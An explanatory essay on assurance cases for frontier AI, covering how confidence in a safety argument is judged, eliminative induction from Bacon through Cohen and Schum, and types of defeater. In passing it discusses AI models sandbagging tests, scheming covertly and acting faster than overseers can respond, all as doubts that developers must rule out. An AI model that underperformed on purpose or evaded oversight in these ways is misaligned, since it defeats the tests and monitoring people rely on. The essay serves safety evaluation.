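# Eliminative Induction, Defeaters and Confidence in AI Assurance Arguments

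## Assurance cases and the question of how far to believe them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property, such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies write assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, usually before a major decision such as whether to deploy the system. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have also adopted the idea for AI models. Nobody can prove that a complex system will do no harm, so readers of an assurance case have to judge how far to believe it. One family of approaches is to list the ways the argument could be wrong and try to rule them out, gaining confidence as fewer remain.

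In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2015) divides a case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states the property, the evidence is what people have observed or measured about the system, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. Within the argument, a top claim rests on subclaims, which rest on narrower subclaims, down to statements narrow enough for a test result to bear on them directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. For example, a case for a model that people can reach only through the company's own servers does not carry over to the same model once anyone can download it. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until someone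 makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

Here is a small case for an AI model. Its three claims come from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) via *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). One claim is reworded here, and the lines of evidence are only illustrative.

- Top claim: Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
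  - Subclaim A: Even with no safeguards, the system would give no real help to people who carry out conventional cyberattacks.
    - Evidence: reports of tests in which the system failed at tasks modelled on such attacks.
  - Subclaim B: The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
    - Evidence: reports from outside security experts who tried, and failed, to get new methods of attack out of it.

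The reasoning that connects these claims makes this an argument rather than a collection of test reports. To get from A and B to the top claim, one reasons that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so a system that adds to neither adds no unacceptable risk. This assumes that all cyber risk comes from attacks, which leaves out a model that exposes its user's passwords by accident. Rushby gives a similar example from aviation. Engineers who show that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them must still assume that the aircraft has no other mode.

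The step from test reports to subclaim A takes more work, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer has to establish. A red team, people employed to attack the system, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out those strategies either. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at them. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability during deployment, and that the red team is about as good at thinking up attacks as real attackers are. Clymer and colleagues expect trouble with this last claim, because users will build software around the model ("scaffolding") that no red team thought of.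 The inference from a low test score to subclaim A therefore depends on several other claims, and the score provides little evidence for most of them.

Engineers usually draw a case as a diagram, in one of two common notations. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the firm Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The diagrams differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. The methods differ a little more, because CAE users put more effort into the written justification of each step, while GSN users concentrate on the overall structure. Rushby complains that some symbols in both notations, including those for assumptions, have no exact agreed meaning, so two readers can interpret the same diagram differently.

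### Why industries write them, and how AI developers came to

The older way to make machines safe was to study accidents and write rules to prevent repeats. This method works. Boiler explosions in Britain fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though pressures had risen and there were presumably more boilers. People at the time credited better design and operation, including details such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. But the method covers only failures people have already seen, a weakness that matters more as new systems become less like earlier ones.

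Britain's nuclear industry began writing safety cases after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to the operator. Much of the later support for this approach came in response to disasters. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, another at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, and in 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry, and within a decade reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75%. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues found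 little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do, and critics have long warned that a poor case gives false assurance.

The early cases were narratives about the design. The idea of a separate, explicit argument dates from the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose safety-critical shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers found they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. Even after that, the argument was often buried in prose. Reviewers in the 1990s reported having to annotate and cross-reference a safety case before they could find its argument, and the diagrams grew out of that frustration.

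A maker of aircraft software can work through DO-178C, a guideline with 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent in 2025 for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so each developer had to decide how much assurance was enough. Companies did have safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans that list dangerous capabilities, how to test for them and the precautions to take once a model has them. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one by early 2025, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, counted more than eleven in print. A developer that follows its framework fully must still explain why doing so makes a particular model safe enough, and a safety case is meant to provide that explanation.

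AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, began to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, with loss of human control in mind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea's rise through developers' policies and international documents such as the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. The idea also spread as people changed jobs. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she co-led the safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). By the summer of 2026, the format had appeared in the companies' own documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, roughly the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, through eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and a list of limitations. In September, OpenAI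 called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four types, and expect developers to move down the list as models grow more powerful:

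- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nothing to restrain it.
- Control: the model might manage it if left alone, but monitoring, restricted access and similar measures would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model is able to cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

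The small cyber case above is an inability argument. Before its name changed in February 2025, AISI wrote that capability tests were enough to rule out the most serious risks from the models of that time, but it expected this to stop being true. Anthropic's claims of August 2026 already combine several types of argument. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that precautions would probably limit the damage.

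### A probability in the claim, and confidence in the argument

Anthropic claims that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it were present anyway, precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These likelihoods are part of the claims themselves. A reader's confidence in the reasoning behind them is separate, though the two are easy to confuse when both are expressed as numbers.

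In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl, Sett and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. That probability is part of the claim, and someone could understand the claim perfectly and still think the argument for it poor.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. One in twenty of these forecasts has been wrong, so if the past is a guide, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the prediction. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. The difference is perhaps clearer when the forecast is itself a percentage. If a forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain, a listener can still wonder whether this forecaster's percentages are reliable.

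Unlike the forecaster in the analogy, who can check a prediction every evening, an AI developer who puts the chance of disaster below one in ten million a year gets almost no feedback on that estimate. A few years without a disaster would look the same if the true chance were one in ten thousand. Because there is no track record to consult, confidence has to come from examining the argument.

It matters a great deal when the claimed probability is tiny. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in an argument that the yearly risk is one in ten million, and thinks that if the argument is wrong the risk could be one in a thousand. The reader's overall estimate is then

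0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in twenty thousand, some five hundred times the figure in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Tightening the claim to one in a billion would change the total by almost nothing, whereas raising confidence from 95% to 99% would cut it to about a fifth.

A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast the very strong claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all with the weaker claim that the chance of harm above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. The same evidence may justify more confidence in the weaker claim. Safety engineers see this pattern in graded reliability targets, where a demonstration that a system meets a demanding grade gives people even more confidence that it meets the grade below.

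Researchers disagree about what confidence measures. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh ask whether it is how likely the claim is to be true or how justified someone is in believing it. They preferred to count how many of the known doubts someone has eliminated. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, treat confidence as a degree of belief and would express it as a probability.

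### Piling up support and removing doubt

Goodenough and colleagues liken an assurance case to a legal case, in which attorneys argue from evidence to a verdict. But a trial has attorneys on both sides, while the person writing an assurance case starts with a single claim, gathers evidence for it, and usually works for the organisation that wants the system approved. Rushby's largest worry about the method is therefore confirmation bias. People tend to look for information that confirms what they already think, and a case written for one system may have few readers beyond its developers and a regulator.

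Favourable evidence is also easy to collect, even when a system is unsafe. An aircraft with a fatal flaw lands safely on most of its flights. A model that would give real help with an attack in one conversation out of a thousand produces 999 genuine, harmless transcripts, all consistent with the claim that it is safe. Each safe landing or harmless transcript is weak evidence, and any number of them can accumulate while the claim stays false. In a simple example from Goodenough and colleagues, a system counts as safe because its makers have eliminated hazards A and B, but more evidence about hazard A cannot show whether there is a hazard C.

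One remedy is to bring in people who will try to refute the argument. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators put the AI system on trial by reviewing a "risk case" beside each safety case. Barrett and colleagues assume that developers have blind spots about their own systems, so they want challengers from outside the company. OpenAI's guidelines include a version of this. According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, the training team has to answer it, and any senior reviewer can veto the training run. However, the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI.

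Critics also need to know what to look for. Suppose a model passes a dangerous-capability test by failing fifty hacking tasks that would have been alarming had it solved them. The developer can add support by setting fifty more tasks of the same sort, which the model also fails. Or the developer can ask how the model might have failed the tasks and still be dangerous. Perhaps the testers gave it poor instructions or clumsy tools. Fifty more failures would not settle that doubt, because the same poor set-up would spoil every run. Fine-tuning the model on worked solutions and testing it again does help settle it. If the model still fails, the testers can largely dismiss the possibility that it had the ability and they failed to elicit it. Clymer and colleagues called this kind of fine-tuning the gold standard for inability arguments, at least for the strategies that the worked solutions cover.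 The model might also have failed on purpose, and that doubt needs a separate check.

Goodenough and colleagues call such a reason for doubt a defeater. They propose that confidence in a claim should rise as people identify and eliminate defeaters, and they trace the principle to Francis Bacon.

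## Eliminative induction from Bacon to Cohen

The English philosopher Francis Bacon published the *Novum Organum* in 1620 to explain how to get from observations to general rules of nature. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, went back to the book because safety engineers had borrowed Bacon's name for a measure of confidence. Bacon's method uses three tables. For a study of heat, the first table lists cases where heat is present, such as lightning and the sun's rays. The second lists similar cases without heat, such as moonlight. The third compares degrees of heat, in one thing at different times or between different things.

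The induction begins only then. The investigator looks for a property that is always present with heat, always absent without it, and always increases or decreases with it. The property must also be a special case of something more general. Light accompanies heat in many instances in the first table, but moonlight warms nothing, so Bacon rejected light and settled on a kind of motion.

Bacon rejected induction by "simply listing positive instances" because he thought it drew conclusions from too few facts. An investigator with only the first table could add flames and lightning strikes for years, and all of them would fit the theory that heat is light, but one entry about the moon refutes it. In Bacon's view, a rule gains support from the number of different relevant circumstances in which it has held, and a single counterexample overturns it. He also wanted to establish degrees of certainty,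 but the book gives no way to measure them, and he never wrote the later volume that was to define his induction more precisely.

### Cohen's method of relevant variables

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen supplied a system of grades in 1970. In his method, each field of research has its own list of relevant variables, which are types of circumstance, such as temperature. A variable belongs on the list if changing it has been enough to falsify at least one generalisation in that field. Researchers order the list, starting with the variable they judge most likely to falsify a new generalisation. They base that judgement partly on experience.

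Cohen's favourite illustration was the work of the biologist Karl von Frisch, who showed in 1914 that honeybees see colour. Von Frisch fed bees from a transparent dish of sugar water on blue card and checked whether they came back to the blue. They did, but they could have been using a cue other than colour. A bee might remember where the dish stood, or recognise the smell of the card. A colour-blind bee might recognise the blue card by its shade of grey. Von Frisch therefore varied the other features of the food source to see whether any of them explained the result better.

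Here is a simplified version of Cohen's scheme for this case, with three variables in an invented order:

1. Test t₁ moves the blue card around among grey ones.
2. Test t₂ moves the card and also changes the shades of grey.
3. Test t₃ moves the card, changes the greys and also changes the smell.

Each test includes the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that passes t₃ must also pass t₁ and t₂. Later tests therefore need many more conditions. If each variable has four settings, t₁ needs four, t₂ needs 16 and t₃ needs 64. Cohen wrote the grade of support as i|n, where tᵢ is the last test the hypothesis has passed and n is the number of tests. If the bees keep finding the blue card until the smell changes, the hypothesis that they see colour has grade 2|3.

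Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, counts grades slightly differently, giving the lowest positive grade to a hypothesis that has held under normal conditions with nothing varied. Levi adds that a hypothesis that fails a test keeps the grade it had earned, because it still holds in the conditions covered by the tests it passed. Cohen was more forgiving of counterexamples than Bacon and treated many of them as information about where a rule applies, much as the scope of a safety case limits where its argument holds.

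Repeating a test cannot raise the grade, but it can lower it by showing that an earlier pass was a mistake. If von Frisch had run t₂ with a thousand more bees, he would have been more certain that they passed it, but he would have learned nothing about smell.

Cohen made the same point about statistical claims. Suppose engineers run a pump for ten thousand hours in a cool laboratory and estimate its failure rate. Another ninety thousand hours in the same laboratory would narrow the margin of error but would not show that the rate is the same in a hot engine room. To show that, the engineers have to vary the temperature. They can always enlarge the sample, but the claim may be unable to reach a higher grade however much they test, because the failure rate may really change with temperature.

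### Why the grades are only ranks

Suppose one hypothesis about bees has grade 2|3 and another has 1|3 on the same list. The first has passed every test the second has passed, plus one more. This ranks the first higher but does not show how far apart they are. The step from 1 to 2 may involve a variable that often falsifies hypotheses, and the step from 2 to 3 one that rarely does. Subtracting or averaging the grades would assume, without reason, that the steps are equal.

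Comparisons between fields fail for a similar reason. Cohen rejected grading hypotheses in different fields by the number of trials they had passed. He suggested that whether a bird is mating may matter more to its plumage than temperature does, while in drug research pregnancy may matter less than medical history. A hypothesis about plumage and one about drugs could therefore each pass two tests out of three and have quite different support. Only the ends of the scale, no resistance to the listed variables and full resistance to them, mean the same in every field.

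The problem can arise even between two versions of the same product. If one manufacturer's system passes three tests and a competitor's passes four, the competitor's is not necessarily better supported, since the companies may have run different tests or run them in a different order. Their results can be compared only if both used the same ordered list of tests. Some safety engineers later kept the notation i|n but used it as a plain count of eliminated doubts, ignoring their order.

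### Negation and conjunction

In ordinary probability, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, argues that this rule gives absurd results in court. In his example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, and everyone agrees that only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can testify about any particular person. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator did not pay is 0.501, so on the balance of probabilities the organisers should win. By the same reasoning, they should win against each of the others too, and collect 1,000 admission fees even though 499 people have already paid.

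Cohen blames the requirement that the two sides' probabilities add up to one, which makes the organisers' case the stronger one merely because the spectator's probability is 0.499. Under Cohen's rules, a case can be weak without making the opposing case strong. If a claim has a positive grade, its negation has grade zero, but Levi explains that both can have grade zero when there is no basis for deciding between them. A grade of zero means that nobody has proved the claim to any degree, not that the claim is false.

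The difference also appears in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, where each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that probable will accept that each ticket will lose, and so that no ticket will win, even though one must. In Cohen's system, "this ticket will win" and "this ticket will lose" both have grade zero, so it is sensible to suspend judgement about each ticket.

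The rule for conjunction, the claim that two things are both true, also differs. Ordinary probability multiplies the chance of one by the chance of the other given the first, so two independent claims at 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.81. Cohen denied that this multiplication belongs at the core of legal proof. In his system, according to Levi, the conjunction takes the lower of the two grades. Two claims at grade 3|4 therefore stay at 3|4 when joined, and a long list of claims is as well supported as its weakest member. This looks attractive for an assurance case with dozens of subclaims, but it works only if the grades can be compared, and subclaims about software, human operators and hardware would usually need different lists of tests.

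*Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence* (Schoeman, published online in 2022) disputes that the legal puzzles call for a new kind of probability. It argues that they conflict with mathematical probability only where the law chooses, for policy reasons, to pursue values besides accuracy. One can agree that the chance is 0.501 and still think that a court should demand some evidence about the particular spectator before it rules. The rodeo would then be a problem for a legal standard that requires only a probability above one half. This seems right about the rodeo, but it leaves open how to describe evidence that is merely missing, and Cohen's zero is useful for that.

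### Schum's witness

Cohen's grades apply to a single step, from test results to a general rule. David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, extended them to arguments with several steps. A typical example is a witness who says that some event occurred. Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence*, divides the inference from the testimony to the event as follows:

- From "the witness says it happened" to "the witness believes it happened". This depends on veracity, because people sometimes lie.
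- From that belief to "the witness's senses gave evidence of it". This depends on objectivity, because people also believe what they expect or want.
- From that sensory evidence to "it happened". This depends on observational sensitivity, which covers both the witness's senses and the conditions at the time.

To grade the witness, a court asks questions about each step. Suppose it has six questions about veracity and gets favourable answers to four. In Schum's scheme, the court may then believe at grade 4/6 that the witness is sincere, and carry that belief into the next step. If it also gets favourable answers to three of five questions about objectivity and six of seven about the senses, the number of open questions rises from two after the first step to four after the second and five after the third. Anyone who accepts the testimony assumes that these five would not change the conclusion,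 and this assumption covers more questions as the chain gets longer.

Adding up open questions in this way seems to conflict with the rule that grades are only ranks. Schum stated that rule repeatedly, yet a 1991 work also gave a formula that added the grades from all three steps. Graydon suggests a reading that avoids the contradiction by keeping the three ranks separate. A witness with ranks 4, 3 and 6 is then at least as credible as one with 3, 3 and 5, provided the court asked both the same questions in the same order. A witness with 5, 2 and 6 ranks higher than either on veracity but lower on objectivity, so the ranks don't show who is more credible overall. This is a limitation for a regulator who has to choose between two complete arguments.

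Schum also shows that the steps can be hard to see until someone writes them down. At the trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti in 1921, a police officer testified that he had tried to keep Sacco from putting his hands under his coat, where Sacco was carrying a pistol. Sacco denied it. The judge told the jurors that the testimony was powerful evidence that Sacco knew he had killed a payroll guard. Schum tried to reconstruct the argument and needed eight steps. One was that people who intend to escape from arresting officers usually know they have committed a crime. But Sacco said he had been distributing seditious literature, which was illegal at the time. That crime would explain an attempt to escape just as well, and the officer's testimony does nothing to rule it out.

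### Elimination in ordinary probability

Elimination does not require Cohen's grades. Most philosophers and logicians who work on inductive logic use ordinary conditional probability, and Bayes' rule says how a probability should change when evidence arrives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E. If E could not have occurred under a hypothesis, P(E | H) is zero for it, and so is P(H | E). The probabilities of the surviving hypotheses then rise in proportion until they total 1. Norton (2007) calls this "refute and rescale" in *Probability Disassembled*.

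The following probabilities for why the AI model failed fifty hacking tasks are invented. The hypothesis that the model lacks the ability has probability 0.4. Two rivals are that the testers gave it poor tools (0.3) and that it failed on purpose (0.2). The remaining 0.1 covers explanations that nobody has listed. Further work then rules out the two named rivals, one after the other.

| | At the start | Poor tools ruled out | Both rivals ruled out |
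|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the ability | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Testers gave it poor tools | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Model failed on purpose | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Unlisted explanations | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The final probability of the hypothesis is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Elimination cannot raise it further, because no listed alternatives remain. The probability of the unlisted explanations has also doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2, so the hypothesis is still four times as probable as all of them together, as it was at the start. For the hypothesis to reach 0.95 from the same starting value of 0.4, the unlisted explanations would have had to start at about 0.02.

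These figures assume that the new findings were as probable under the unlisted explanations as under the hypothesis. They also assume perfect refutation, which is rare. If each finding had instead been a tenth as probable under the rival it was aimed at as under the hypothesis, the hypothesis would have ended at about 0.73. A refuted rival should usually keep a small probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a hypothesis from zero, even if the refutation was mistaken.

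Bayes' rule also explains Bacon's complaint about positive instances. A result that is equally probable under every surviving hypothesis changes none of their probabilities, so fifty more failures with the same poor tools would settle little. Cohen knew of attempts to explain the value of varied evidence through ordinary probability, but thought his own method explained it better.

Each approach has a drawback. Someone using Bayes' rule must assign a probability to the unlisted explanations. As Norton points out, a low probability expresses disbelief, not ignorance, so assigning 0.1 means judging an unlisted explanation unlikely. A person with no idea what might be missing has little basis for that judgment. Cohen's grades avoid the guess, but a regulator cannot use them to determine whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million.

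### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The main objection to eliminative induction is that it supports a claim only as far as the list of alternatives is complete. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They looked for an undiscovered planet near the Sun and for a belt of smaller bodies, but did not find enough matter to explain the difference. Ruling these out did not make the remaining ideas true, because the correct explanation was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915 and which nobody could have listed in 1860. The philosopher Kyle Stanford named this the problem of unconceived alternatives and argued that it has arisen often in the history of science.

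The objection is more serious than it looks from the leftover 0.2 in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that, as true evidence accumulates, any useful logic of this kind should tend to show that false hypotheses are probably false and true ones probably true. If the real reason for the model's failures is one of the unlisted explanations, eliminating the two named rivals raises a false hypothesis from 0.4 to 0.8. The investigators are then further from the truth than when they started, even though every refutation was correct.

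One response is to divide the possibilities so that nothing can fall outside them, but this moves the difficulty from writing the list to eliminating one very broad item on it. If every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, for example, someone still has to rule out "novel", which contains all the attacks nobody has imagined. Broad categories can still help when there is long experience to check them against. Schum searched more than fifty legal treatises and found 24 questions that lawyers ask about a witness's credibility, all of which fitted under veracity, objectivity or observational sensitivity. This is decent evidence that the categories cover what lawyers have thought of, though a new technology has no such literature to search. Schum also conceded that a critic can always split a step further, for instance by asking whether a witness's belief has changed since the event.

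Cohen answers this by making each grade relative to the variables that researchers recognise at the time. A full grade means only that the hypothesis has passed the tests for every variable on the current list, and later discoveries can lower it. Bees see ultraviolet light, so two grey cards that look identical to a person may look different to a bee. An experimenter who did not know this could not have listed ultraviolet as a variable. If researchers added it at the top of the list, a hypothesis with grade 3|3 would drop to 0|4 until someone ran the new first test.

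In the Bayesian version, a search that finds no missing alternatives can count as evidence for the hypothesis. At one point in the earlier example, the hypothesis had a probability of 0.8 and the unlisted explanations had 0.2. Suppose an outside team then looks for further explanations, with an even chance of finding the right one if it is missing from the list, and finds nothing. That result is half as probable if the right explanation is missing as it is if the hypothesis is true, so the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. Three independent searches of the same quality would raise it to about 0.97. But the searches may not be independent, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It is also hard to measure a team's chance of noticing something that no one has yet noticed.

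Engineers mostly give a practical reply. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody will identify every defeater, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard, because a system's surroundings change and people use it in ways its designers never imagined. They ask developers to identify as many as is "reasonable and practicable". A reviewer can check whether developers looked hard enough to meet this standard, but meeting it does not show that the list is complete. Graydon and three colleagues proposed in 2011 that developers write a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument, including a claim that they have identified the gaps in their knowledge. Developers then have to defend how they searched, and a critic can object that the search was poor without naming a missing alternative.

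## Three kinds of defeater and how they are found

Engineers took the term "defeater" from the study of defeasible reasoning, which justifies a conclusion that new information can later undermine. The American philosopher John Pollock did much of the groundwork. In one of his examples, something looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as a reliable witness's report that the thing is white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, such as the discovery that red lights are shining on the thing and could make it look red whatever its colour. Its appearance is then no longer evidence that it is red, but the lights are not evidence that it is another colour, because red things also look red under red light.

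In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) use three kinds of defeater and maintain that there are no others. Their example is the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". It has a claim (Tweety can fly), a piece of evidence (Tweety is a bird) and an unstated inference rule (if something is a bird, it can fly).

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
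- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence: Tweety is a bat.
- An undercutting defeater is a condition under which the evidence can be true and the conclusion still uncertain: Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies, and may not be able to fly yet.

Bats can fly, so the claim about Tweety is true in the second case even though the argument for it fails. Likewise, showing that a safety argument fails does not show that the system is dangerous.

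Now take an argument about an AI model: the model failed the hacking tests, so it cannot give attackers serious help. The evidence is the record of failures, and the rule is that a model that fails these tests cannot give serious help. Goodenough and colleagues begin undermining defeaters with "But" and the other two kinds with "Unless", which gives something like this:

- Rebutting: Unless a criminal group has already used the model to break into a network that it could not have entered alone.
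- Undermining: But the scoring program marked correct solutions as failures.
- Undercutting: Unless attackers need help with only one step, such as writing a convincing email to an employee, and every test required a complete attack.

Each of these defeaters calls for different work. More tests will not help if the first is true. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses to evidence against a claim: fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the evidence is mistaken, or accept lower confidence. Someone has to rescore the transcripts to address the doubt about the scoring program. The doubt about single steps can remain even if the existing tests and their scoring are perfect, so the developer needs new tests.

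### Where the boundaries blur

A model may fail tasks on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The type of defeater this creates depends on how the evidence is worded. If the evidence reads "the model did not complete the tasks", it is still true when the model sandbags, but sandbagging undercuts the inference that the model cannot complete them. If the evidence reads "results showing that the model cannot complete the tasks", sandbagging makes the evidence false and so undermines it.

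The engineers' own examples vary in the same way. In 2013, Goodenough and colleagues considered a design review that found no ambiguous markings on a medical device's keypad. They classed the possibility that the review was deficient as undercutting. In Goodenough's 2015 example, the evidence is an analysis "showing no statically detectable coding errors", meaning errors that a tool can find without running the program. Here the possibility that human reviewers overlooked an error is undermining. Both doubts are about careless reviewing, but the keypad evidence is only that reviewers found no problem, whereas the coding evidence is a claim that no such errors exist. The label matters little as long as the doubt is listed, but it could be missed if the people checking the evidence assume that the people checking the inference will deal with it.

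In Pollock's account, a doubt about a premise is a rebutting or undercutting defeater for the reasoning that led to that premise. Later work on formal argumentation made such doubts a third kind, called undermining defeaters.

A larger difference is in what counts as a defeater. For Pollock, a defeater is something the reasoner has grounds to believe, and it removes the justification for the conclusion unless something defeats it in turn. Engineers use the word for a *potential* reason for doubt, which they write down before they know whether it is true, so they can list many defeaters for a good argument.

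Some engineers use "defeater" even more broadly. Graydon and Lehman (2025), who work at NASA, point out in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that published examples are sometimes failures of the machine, such as a loss of power. These are problems for the system rather than problems for the argument, such as a backup supply that nobody tested. Engineers already have methods for finding system failures, and Graydon and Lehman ask whether searching for defeaters adds to those methods or replaces them.

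### Defeating a defeater

A defeater is itself a claim, so it can have defeaters of its own. If the red lights turn out to have been off, the thing's appearance is again a reason to believe that it is red. If the developer trains the model on worked solutions and it still fails the hacking tests, this counts against sandbagging, and the original failures support the developer's claim again. A critic may reply that the training did not bring out an ability the model was hiding. The claim then loses that support until the developer answers the new objection. In a single chain like this one, the original argument stands if the latest objection has been answered.

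Refuting a defeater restores only the support it took away. Showing that no criminal group has used the model removes a counterexample, but it doesn't prove that the model is harmless. The chain of doubts and answers also has no natural end. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues answer the doubt about the review by claiming that it followed accepted practice. They stop there because they judge that no further doubt is credible, but a reviewer can reopen that judgement.

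Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should merely restore the earlier confidence or increase it. The answer seems to depend on whether the earlier confidence already allowed for the defeater. Suppose one reader gives the claim a probability of 0.7, sandbagging 0.2 and all other explanations 0.1. Ruling out sandbagging raises the claim to 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. A second reader gives the claim and the other explanations the same relative weight but has never thought of sandbagging, and so starts at 0.875. This reader drops to 0.7 when a critic mentions sandbagging and returns to 0.875 when the developer rules it out, so the refutation only restores the earlier confidence.

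### How people look for defeaters

The most direct method is to go through the argument and look for counterexamples to each claim, faults in each piece of evidence and exceptions to each rule. Writing the rules out helps, because people rarely question an unstated step.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a sequence of searches, with the developer revising the case after each. The team that wrote the case searches first. It can hold a premortem, in which members imagine that the case has failed and ask for the most likely reason. It can also use a checklist, and the one Barrett and colleagues provide covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, missing considerations and psychological biases. Some items are specific enough to find defeaters, such as whether a key term keeps its meaning throughout, since "uplift" might be used more strictly near the top of the argument than lower down.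 Other items, such as whether the team has acknowledged "unknown unknowns", don't indicate where to look.

Experts in the same organisation who did not help to build the case then act as internal challengers, followed by outside reviewers. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases of developers and challengers to largely cancel out, as those of opposing lawyers are supposed to. This seems optimistic when the challenger is an outsider with a few weeks and partial access, facing a team that has worked on the system for years.

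Dividing an assurance case among several people can hide problems that lie between its parts. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe a case for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams. Four engineers each wrote the branch for one subsystem. One branch claimed that absorbers would safely stop stray particles. This was true only if the beam had its normal density, which a different subsystem was responsible for. The engineers recorded the dependence as a defeater and answered it with material from another branch. All six links they found between branches lay beneath defeaters.

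Reviewers of AI safety cases have begun to use similar methods. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two reviewers took separate branches of a case that a model could not covertly pursue its own aims. They listed defeaters for every element, then criticised each other's work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) draws its defeaters from an earlier case, a group brainstorm and the drafting process, and lists the target, status and severity of each in a table. One defeater targets the claim that AI agents under oversight could cause harm only if they were as stealthy as the best humans. The defeater is that an agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if they can see what it is doing. The table rates it as high in severity and lists it as unresolved.

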